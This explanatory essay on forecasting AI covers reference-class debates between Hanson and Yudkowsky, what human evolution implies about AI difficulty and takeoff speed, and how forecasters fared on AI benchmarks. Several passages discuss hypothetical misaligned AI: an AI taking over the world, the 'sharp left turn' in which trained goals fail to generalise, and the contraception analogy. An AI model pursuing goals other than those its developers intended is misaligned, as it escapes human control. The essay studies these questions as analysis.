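Hanson's class contains only innovations that changed the growth rate of the whole economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he grants that most innovations, even fire, writing and computers, did not. So we can't tell from the growth record that AI belongs with farming and industry, and Hanson argues for that separately. Each sector of a rich economy, such as manufacturing, transport or energy, is a small part of the whole, so even a spectacular improvement in one can't raise overall growth much. But about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. A machine that could replace human labour would therefore affect everything, and factories could produce such machines far faster than parents can raise and educate workers.

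Hanson needs this causal argument about AI to make his reference class relevant to it. Someone who expects AI to keep helping workers instead of replacing them could accept all of his growth figures and still put AI in the same class as computers.

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson also predicted from the class that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world. He thought that the first people to adopt a new way of growing had gained less over everyone else with each transition. Britain started the industrial revolution, for example, but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Ideas now spread more easily, and economies depend on one another more. He also warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception.

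### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky did think it was an exception. He expected an AI that could improve its own design to pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps very quickly. He and Hanson argued about this for weeks in late 2008, in posts they later collected in a book. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it over 10%.

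Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about method in 2005. Hanson had suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (2005) objected that people choose such reference classes after deciding on the answer. He asked why Hanson hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Kahneman's colleague hadn't needed to invent a class for the textbook project, because other curriculum teams were the obvious comparison. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "outside view" for cases like that, in which an expert can report what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

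Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo's paper on the subject set no such limit. He thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view was usually a big improvement.

Yudkowsky's second objection was that AI differs more from farming and industry than those two differ from each other. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he gives the example of a student who planned to finish his last three assignments nine or ten days early but finished them only one or two days early. If the student now plans to finish eight days early, we should expect him to finish about one day early, whatever reasons he gives. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, but he doesn't think self-improving AI belongs in the same barrel as farming and industry.

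This objection is less damaging to Hanson's class than it may seem, because the class is so varied. Animal brains growing over 550 million years have very little in common with a factory economy, and someone could reasonably think that AI is closer to the factories than the brains are. But if AI fits the class only because its members are so unlike one another, the class is a weak basis for predictions about AI.

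His third objection was that Hanson's answer was too precise. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand every part of it, and statistics work well for homework and software projects. For events that change the underlying causes, Yudkowsky recommends a *weak inside view*, which means thinking through the causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments overwhelmingly favour one side. His example is Moore's law, which depended on human engineers. If minds a million times faster did their work, he would expect progress to speed up, but he wouldn't say by how much or assume it would still follow an exponential curve.

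He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth eras didn't continue. Hanson gave that a probability of a quarter to a half. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time measured in days. So the two agreed more about the strength of the evidence than one would guess from the figure of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

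### Hanson's replies

Hanson rejected the claim that he was relying on surface similarities while Yudkowsky reasoned from deep causes. He thought both of them were choosing *abstractions*, descriptions that leave out some details to highlight others. We need a hammer's weight and volume to judge how hard it is to carry, but its colour and texture to judge whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing it with a mask isn't superficial for that second purpose. He claimed that growth economics offers suitable abstractions for AI, and that thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had developed his own, which few others had used.

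Yudkowsky answered that choosing an abstraction already takes causal reasoning. We can predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because others who drank it have died, or because we know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Causal reasoning of the second kind can work for something that has never happened before, if we understand the parts. Manheim makes a similar point, that a forecaster needs a model before she can pick a reference class. But this argument doesn't show that Yudkowsky understood the parts of a future AI well enough, which was Hanson's complaint.

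In 2010 Yudkowsky accused Hanson of using the outside view to stop the argument. Hanson objected that he had spent far more time than most people answering Yudkowsky, and that his case had never rested only on extending the growth series. He suggested that they discuss how reliable and ambiguous each abstraction was, and how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" had served others who had used them. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end the conversation, but still thought the warning about excuses had that effect.

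Hanson also proposed settling the question of method with a list of past topics and their dates, the view that each style of analysis suggested at the time, and a judgement about who turned out to be right. He was sceptical of the weak inside view but said he would defer to systematic data. Yudkowsky had wondered about the same thing in 2008, and couldn't think of a case in which the two styles had clashed. Tetlock's and Luu's records don't help, because neither sorted forecasts by style of analysis. A weak inside view would also be hard to score, since it usually comes without numbers or dates.

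The dispute affects whether people work on AI problems now or wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that most problems are better left until they appear in a substantial form. He allows for exceptions, such as an early choice that people can't revisit, so the decision depends mostly on arguments that AI is an exception.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument *reference class tennis*. One person names a class, the other returns a different one, and there is no agreed rule for deciding who has won. A LessWrong user called taw, for instance, dismissed the idea of a coming intelligence explosion because it belongs with "beliefs in coming of a new world", which he claimed had never come true. These are some of the classes in play:

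| Class | Members | What it implies about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth accelerations | Farming, industry | The economy doubles every few weeks, and many people share the gains |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Large gains, after decades of reorganisation |
| Failed prophecies of a new world | The apocalypse in the Book of Daniel | Nothing much happens |
| Overhyped inventions | Flying cars, free energy | It arrives late or matters less than its promoters claim |
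| Changes in how design happens | The origin of life, the start of human design | Anyone who expects business as usual is far too cautious |

The last class is Yudkowsky's own. He offered it to show how easy it is to come up with a reference class, and said he would rather not reason by analogy at all. He also pointed out that someone will always be able to claim afterward that they chose the right class. They could say AI was like the origin of life if one AI takes over, or like farming if the whole economy speeds up.

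Several of these classes are defined by their outcomes. Failed prophecies and overhyped inventions include only disappointments, so their base rate of success is zero. By contrast, Hanson's class leaves out every invention that people expected to transform growth and that didn't. A fairer class would include both successes and failures, as does the list of innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely in 1967, before anyone knew the results. Even with a fair list, a forecaster has to decide whether to count all the innovations or only those most like AI. This choice changes the base rate, because Kahn and Wiener's record was much better in computing than overall.

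The failure of every past prophecy doesn't justify giving the next one a 0% chance. If it starts from even odds, Davidson's rule gives the next prophecy a chance of about 1% after a hundred failures. The record of prophecies that everyone will die could hardly include a success, because nobody would be left to write it down.

Some of the answers in the table are also compatible. Electrification took forty years to raise productivity, all within Hanson's industrial era. AI could spread through firms as slowly as electric motors did and still bring about an era of faster growth later, once machines could do most of the work.

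In *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky prefers to argue about causes because two people with different "self-evident" reference classes have no way to make progress, whereas two people who disagree about a mechanism can at least look for evidence on how it works. The Plato in his dialogue replies that they may only be coming to agree on something foolish. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky was himself putting AI in a reference class, things best understood from their details, while pretending not to.

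### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for far more than reference classes. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo quotes someone who told him that we can understand an AGI takeoff only through outside views, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count. He proposed that people drop the term and say what they are actually doing.

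He listed, from memory of hundreds of conversations, the practices that people called the outside view. These included extrapolating a trend, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting an estimate for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. People had called one well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive both an inside view and an outside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

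His main worry was that people trust these practices because of reference class forecasting's good reputation. Suppose someone thinks AI researchers are too optimistic and adds ten years to their forecast. Flyvbjerg also corrects for optimism, but he bases the size of his correction on 172 completed roads, while the ten years come from intuition and may ignore biases in the other direction. Evidence about roads is no reason to trust that number. Some of the other practices have their own evidence, such as Farmer and Lafond's tests of trend extrapolation, but people have to cite that evidence instead of Kahneman's.

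Kokotajlo thought each of these tools was appropriate in some situations. He suggested calling a comparison an *analogy* when it has few cases or the similarities are weak. By that standard, Hanson's growth eras and most of the classes in the table are probably analogies.

Critics replied that the looser term is still useful. One said that it separates looking for patterns from reasoning about mechanisms, which helps people keep track of an argument's purpose. Another had found that remembering to take an outside view, in the broad sense, often improved his predictions. He thought people should drop a word only temporarily, to check what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by his own proposal. Both sides relied only on personal experience.

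Yudkowsky expected the proposal to fail for a different reason. He predicted people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" and go on picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted. Kokotajlo still thought the change would help, because anyone who says "reference class" invites the questions of which class they mean and why it is the best one.

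## What does the one known case of general intelligence tell us?

People who dislike an outside view on AI can always propose another reference class, as Yudkowsky did in answer to Hanson's growth eras. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* points out that we know of only one planet where intelligent life has arisen, so nobody can do the same for general intelligence, the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds one's ancestors never faced.

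People have drawn three conclusions about AI from human evolution: that engineers can build human-level AI fairly soon, that its abilities may improve very suddenly, and that it may not want what its developers trained it to want. These conclusions rely on different parts of that history, so one can be sound even if the others are not.

### Could evolution have been lucky?

Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, but people often use them to argue that it is also within reach. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had achieved long before engineers did. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, people can probably do so too before long.

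Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument assumes intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve. We can't infer that from its having evolved here, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. This is an *observation selection effect*, a distortion that arises because people can observe a case only if it turned out a certain way.

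Suppose the universe has ten billion planets with life, and we initially think intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve. It appears on one such planet in ten if it is easy and on one in a million if it is hard. An astronomer who picked one of these planets at random and found intelligence there would have strong evidence that it is easy to evolve, because that discovery is 100,000 times as likely if it is.

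But we didn't pick Earth at random. There would be about a billion civilisations if intelligence is easy to evolve and 10,000 if it is hard, and every one of them would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we reason as if we were a random member of all actual observers. We were then certain to make this observation either way, so the odds stay even.

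The observation is neutral only if there are enough planets. If the universe had just ten planets with life, the chance of at least one civilisation would be 65% if intelligence is easy and 0.001% if it is hard, so the existence of any civilisation would be strong evidence that intelligence is easy. Shulman and Bostrom give one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ as an example of a hard case. Given that we exist, that rate remains plausible only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, as some cosmological theories hold.

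Other philosophers add the *self-indication assumption*, that our own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Intelligence being easy would produce 100,000 times as many civilisations, so we should favour it by that factor, just as the astronomer did:

| Observation and way of reasoning | If easy | If hard | Odds in favour of easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomer checks a random planet | 10% chance | 0.0001% chance | 100,000 to 1 |
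| We observe ourselves, self-sampling, ten billion planets | Certain | Certain | Even |
| We observe ourselves, self-sampling, ten planets | 65% chance | 0.001% chance | 65,000 to 1 |
| We observe ourselves, self-indication, ten billion planets | 1 billion civilisations | 10,000 civilisations | 100,000 to 1 |

The self-indication assumption can overwhelm almost any other evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't so hard to evolve, even if everything else suggested that it was. It also implies that if there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us, they certainly exist. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the two assumptions, but conclude that self-indication strongly supports the argument from evolution to AI, whereas self-sampling makes it depend on the details of Earth's history.

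### Carter's hard steps

One of those details is how long intelligence took to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, roughly as long as a planet like Earth stays habitable. He saw no reason for the two periods to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

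In his model, evolution has to pass a few *hard steps*, each of which would take longer on average than the planet remains habitable. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only from those who succeed. A hard lock might take ten hours or a million years on average, but in the successful attempts it takes about a quarter of an hour either way. We can therefore learn something from the times about how many hard locks there were, but not how hard each one was.

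If a planet stays habitable for T years and intelligence requires n hard steps, then on the planets that succeed,

average time of the last step = nT/(n + 1)

Carter assumed that T was ten billion years, which fits one hard step best. Later climate studies suggest that Earth will stay habitable for only five or six billion years in total. If humans arrived 80% of the way through, the formula gives n = 4. An arrival that early also makes a large number of steps unlikely, since with seven steps only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did.

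In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that humans arrived late because Earth couldn't have supported them earlier. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only the last 9% of Earth's history. If oxygen was bound to build up once photosynthesis had evolved, our late arrival needn't involve luck.

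Biologists often treat a step as unlikely because it happened only once, and Mills and colleagues question this too. The first lineage to take a step may occupy the niche and block the others, or the others may die out without leaving a trace. For example, biologists long thought that free-living bacteria had become the photosynthetic parts of other cells only once. Then they found that a small group of amoebas had acquired its own version 90–140 million years ago. Only three species in this group are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

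Mills and colleagues say they haven't refuted Carter's model. Watson (2025) defends it in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* but accepts that the environment caused long delays. If D is the total time evolution had to wait for the environment, the average time of the last of n steps becomes (nT + D)/(n + 1). With T at 5.7 billion years and D at 1.5 billion, two steps give 4.3 billion years and three give 4.65 billion. Humans arrived after about 4.56 billion years on these figures, so two or three steps fit best. Watson counts the appearance of humans as one of them, since he sees no basic reason a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years.

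Telescopes may help settle this dispute. Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres to be very rare on other planets, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen can form without life, so astronomers would also have to look for other gases. But a survey of many planets would at least provide a base rate for photosynthesis.

Even if Carter is right, engineers may not have to repeat the hard steps. Watson's best candidates for the earlier steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells, and a computer needs neither. Shulman and Bostrom add that, under the model, evolution is unlikely to have passed more than one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. So intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe without AI being extremely hard to build.

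### Crows and octopuses

Other clever animals could enlarge the class. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses use tools and have good memories. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can be just as impressive. One called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, though nobody had trained her to.

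Animals like crows are useful evidence because we would be here to ask about intelligence even if they had never evolved it. If complex learning had been almost impossible to evolve from a simple nervous system, we would expect to find it only among our own ancestors. Its appearance in several lineages rules out some of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining explanations. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. It may be easy to reach the level of a crow but hard to get from there to a human. Or our wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually adaptable nervous system, which humans, crows and octopuses all inherited. In the last case, the animals aren't independent precedents, because they all benefited from the same stroke of luck.

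No other known species has reached human-level intelligence, so that reference class has only one member. This is only weak evidence that the last step to that level is hard, because humans may have prevented rivals from evolving or driven them extinct.

### The evolution anchor

If intelligence wasn't too hard to evolve, engineers could in principle copy the process by letting programs mutate and compete. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing this would take. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly and multiplied the total by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron requires about 1,000 operations a second. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore have to perform

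10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the required computing power ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, depending on how much detail the model of a neuron includes. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so another century of progress would barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for better immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

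In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in a report on when AI would transform the world. Her *evolution anchor* was the total computation performed by nervous systems since they first evolved, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. It was one of six biological anchors, and she gave it a weight of only 10%. Most of the others were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as capable as a human brain.

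The evolution anchor is roughly an upper limit, but selection effects can raise it. If only one planet in a million gets from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, engineers might have to run the process a million times, which would raise the estimate from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁷. If the unlikely step came earlier, for instance in the origin of complex cells, 10⁴¹ would still be about right.

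Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that how much one needed is a poor guide to how much the other will need. Holden Karnofsky replied that the anchors were still useful for setting rough bounds. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her evolution anchor is now mainly of historical interest, because it's too high to help with forecasts of the next few decades. A data centre performing 10²¹ operations a second would take about three trillion years to perform 10⁴¹. An upper limit that high is compatible with almost any rate of progress, including human-level AI arriving next year.

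### Did human abilities jump?

Yudkowsky also uses evolution to argue about the speed of AI progress. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar in design, but only humans have built nuclear power stations. In a discussion with Christiano (2021), he estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" and less than 10% of our effect on the environment. Our ancestors never needed to understand metallurgy or nuclear physics, but natural selection for making hand axes and outwitting rivals happened to produce a brain that could learn both. He concludes that a small improvement in design can add a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI may make a similar leap.

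The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already replied to this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution selected for reproduction, not technological ability, and that human technology appeared suddenly as a side effect. But AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so he expected usefulness to improve more steadily. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

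Christiano added that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the chimpanzee comparison. Suppose there is a 30% chance that evolution would have produced a leap as a side effect even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. The leap is then at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely if intelligence normally improves in jumps as it is if intelligence improves smoothly. Someone who was 20% confident in jumps beforehand should end up no more than 45% confident. The 30% figure is invented, and people who disagree about evolution will disagree about it too.

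Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because he thinks Christiano shows only that AI development differs from evolution and then returns to his original expectation of smooth progress. Yudkowsky argues that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a small change with enormous effects, so such changes exist and AI developers might find one too. He grants that a slightly worse AI will come first, but thinks this may not matter much. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced far less power.

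In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually select for whatever makes their systems more capable. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. When a reader asked why he had nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, Ngo answered that after so many layers of argument, he was less sure that they were still discussing the right thing.

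He also described how steady improvement could have sudden effects. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives about ten rounds of teaching on average, compared with about twenty at 95%. A small gain in copying accuracy could therefore make culture accumulate much faster. One commenter pointed out that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

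Another critic thought Ngo had misread Christiano as saying that evolution was bad at producing culture, when Christiano's point was that evolution wasn't selecting for it. The critic compared evolution to a physics student who learns abstract algebra quickly once he needs it for his research. A test of his algebra alone would show a sudden leap, although he had been improving steadily at physics.

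### Which process is like training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that evolution was the wrong process to compare with AI training. The *sharp left turn* is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly spread far beyond what its developers trained, but its good behaviour doesn't spread with them. Those who expect it often compare training with evolution, which slowly built brains that then learned much faster than evolution could.

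Pope thinks human abilities increased suddenly because culture removed an obstacle peculiar to evolution. Most of what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over. Culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI training doesn't have this obstacle, because a network keeps what it learned in earlier steps. Developers also train it on human culture from the start, so it can't make the same sudden gain by discovering culture later.

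*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's account misleading about evolutionary history. Pope's outline says that what a generation learns is lost when that generation dies, but wild crows, for example, pass on ways of using tools. If culture already existed in many animals, its arrival alone can't explain why humans began to advance rapidly and crows didn't.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if we had to discard every precedent whose mechanism we understand and can't find in AI, as Pope's standard of evidence requires, we would have to discard most reference classes. This is a fair objection to Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. But a reference class can still be useful with a few poor members, while an argument from a single case loses most of its force if the mechanism behind it doesn't carry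 over to AI.

### Contraception and goals

The same disagreement affects what evolution can tell us about an AI's goals. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made this comparison in 2022. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about spreading their genes. When humans became able to reason about it, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but went on wanting food and sex.

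Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adding the example of sucralose. The human taste for sweetness evolved to find calories, but sucralose satisfies it while providing almost none. They expect something similar from AI. Training could give a system drives that lead to good results during training but quite different results once it has new options.

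The mismatch in humans is only partial, since most people still want children and there are now over eight billion of us. But a man who cared only about spreading his genes would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, and hardly any men do. The human case is enough to prove that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee a mind that wants that result, but we can't tell from one species how often such a mismatch occurs.

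Pope has also applied his comparison with learning during a lifetime to goals. Genes don't contain an adult's values. They specify how the brain learns and what feels good or bad, and the person's values develop through experience. Training changes an AI's network directly, over and over, which Pope considers closer to this kind of learning than to evolution. The two sides therefore match up human history with AI in different ways:

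| In human history | If evolution is like training | If lifetime learning is like training |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of genes | Training the network | Developers choosing the network's design and how it learns |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the trained AI goes on to learn and do | Training the network |
| What the mismatch suggests | A trained AI may not want what its training selected for | Choosing a learner's design doesn't determine its goals, but training may |

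Pope thinks contraception is weak evidence that training will fail. Early humans' brains rewarded them for eating sweet things, and they came to like sweet things. Their brains never rewarded them for wanting to spread their genes, because they had no concept of spreading genes.

Pope's choice also changes the number of precedents. Evolution produced one species with general intelligence, but billions of people have learned values during their lives. This reference class is much larger, but its members are far from independent because they all have human brains, with social instincts that evolution supplied and an AI may lack. They are also some evidence against easy optimism, since parents and teachers spend years rewarding behaviour they approve of and don't always get adults who value it.

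Neither evolution nor a child's learning closely resembles the training of a language model. Evolution could change a brain only by changing genes, while training changes the network itself. Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of other people's writing, which no child does. Experiments on AI systems might settle which difference matters more, though more facts about human history won't. Researchers could train a system towards one goal and then see what it pursues in unfamiliar conditions.

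Human evolution proves that general intelligence can exist and that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another, because one example is enough to show that something is possible. It is weak evidence about how hard AI is to build, because we can't see the planets where intelligence failed to evolve. It is also weak evidence about how suddenly AI will improve, because we can't see how progress would have gone if evolution had selected for technology from the start. People still dispute what it implies about an AI's goals, because they disagree about which part of human history resembles training.

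## Did forecasters who start from base rates underpredict AI benchmarks?

Arguments from evolution are hard to test because nobody can rerun it. Forecasts of AI *benchmark* scores are easier to check, since a benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to test AI systems. Since 2021, several organisers have asked people to predict these scores a year or more ahead. Superforecasters mostly predicted scores that were too low, and critics often blame their habit of starting from base rates. But many AI researchers also predicted too low, and few people in either group explained how they had reached their numbers.

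### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, MATH, is a set of problems from contests for the best American high-school mathematicians. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The other two test whether a system can recognise what happens in a video, and whether it can still identify images that someone has altered to fool it. Steinhardt found his forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

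Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that the forecasters had expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, but it rose to 50.3%. They had expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it rose to about 68%. They had given scores this high on either benchmark almost no chance. Progress on video was also somewhat faster than they expected, but progress on altered images was slower than expected.

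The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google announced the 50.3% result, from its Minerva system, on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had also predicted about 52% for 2025, so Minerva would still have been three years ahead of that forecast.

These forecasters expected substantial progress. Their predicted rise from 7% to 52% in four years seemed so bold to Steinhardt in 2021 that he doubted his own range would have included it. He thinks the typical machine learning researcher would have predicted even less. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI systems could do.

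The small prizes and the limit that Hypermind's software put on how wide a range people could give don't explain the miss. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts and did much better. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the best scores by June 2023, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better still, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. A later review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), concludes that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while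 superforecasters went on underestimating progress. Two forecasts by one researcher and a comparison with other experts whose forecasts hadn't yet come due are weak evidence for that conclusion.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they argued for four months, but neither side changed the other's mind much.

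By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts, and the last result is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians:

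| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters gave the lower probability each time. The same improvement in language models led to all four results, so they weren't independent. Any one result favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Together, the four probably favour them by a factor much closer to that than to the roughly 65 we would get by multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent.

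The expert figures may also depend on very few people. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five to nine AI experts answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made their own olympiad forecasts in 2021 while arguing about the speed of AI progress. Christiano gave an AI at most an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold by solving five of the six problems, but neither solved the hardest. Yudkowsky had given gold at least twice the probability Christiano had, so the result would move someone who began undecided between them to about 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's view. Neither man started from a base rate, and Christiano's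 8% was almost the same as the experts' average.

On questions about climate technology, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts did on both these questions and the AI ones, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' for hydrogen and carbon removal but less accurate for AI.

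Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a rule that predicted no change and a rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions were easy for these rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

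### Forecasts for 2025

People who expected fast progress did well over a shorter period. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited its readers to predict AI's progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the scores at the end of the year:

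| Benchmark | Late 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

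The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only Cybench's was off by as much as 20 points. Some respondents had an advantage on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, raising the records to 24% and 71.7% respectively. Anyone who answered after seeing those figures had much less left to predict. The survey's respondents were also predicting only one year ahead, whereas the tournament's forecasters had predicted two or three.

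SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty questions were the cause, since earlier checks had suggested an error rate of only 5–10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 problems are 16% of the whole set, so a forecaster could have judged the ability of AI systems correctly and still overestimated the score.

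The best-known forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and then surpass people at everything. In early 2026 the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, graded its predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, although most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, developments that take two years in the scenario would take about three. *AI 2027* is a clear example of the inside view because it relies on a detailed causal story, and it predicted faster progress than occurred, as Kahneman's textbook team did.

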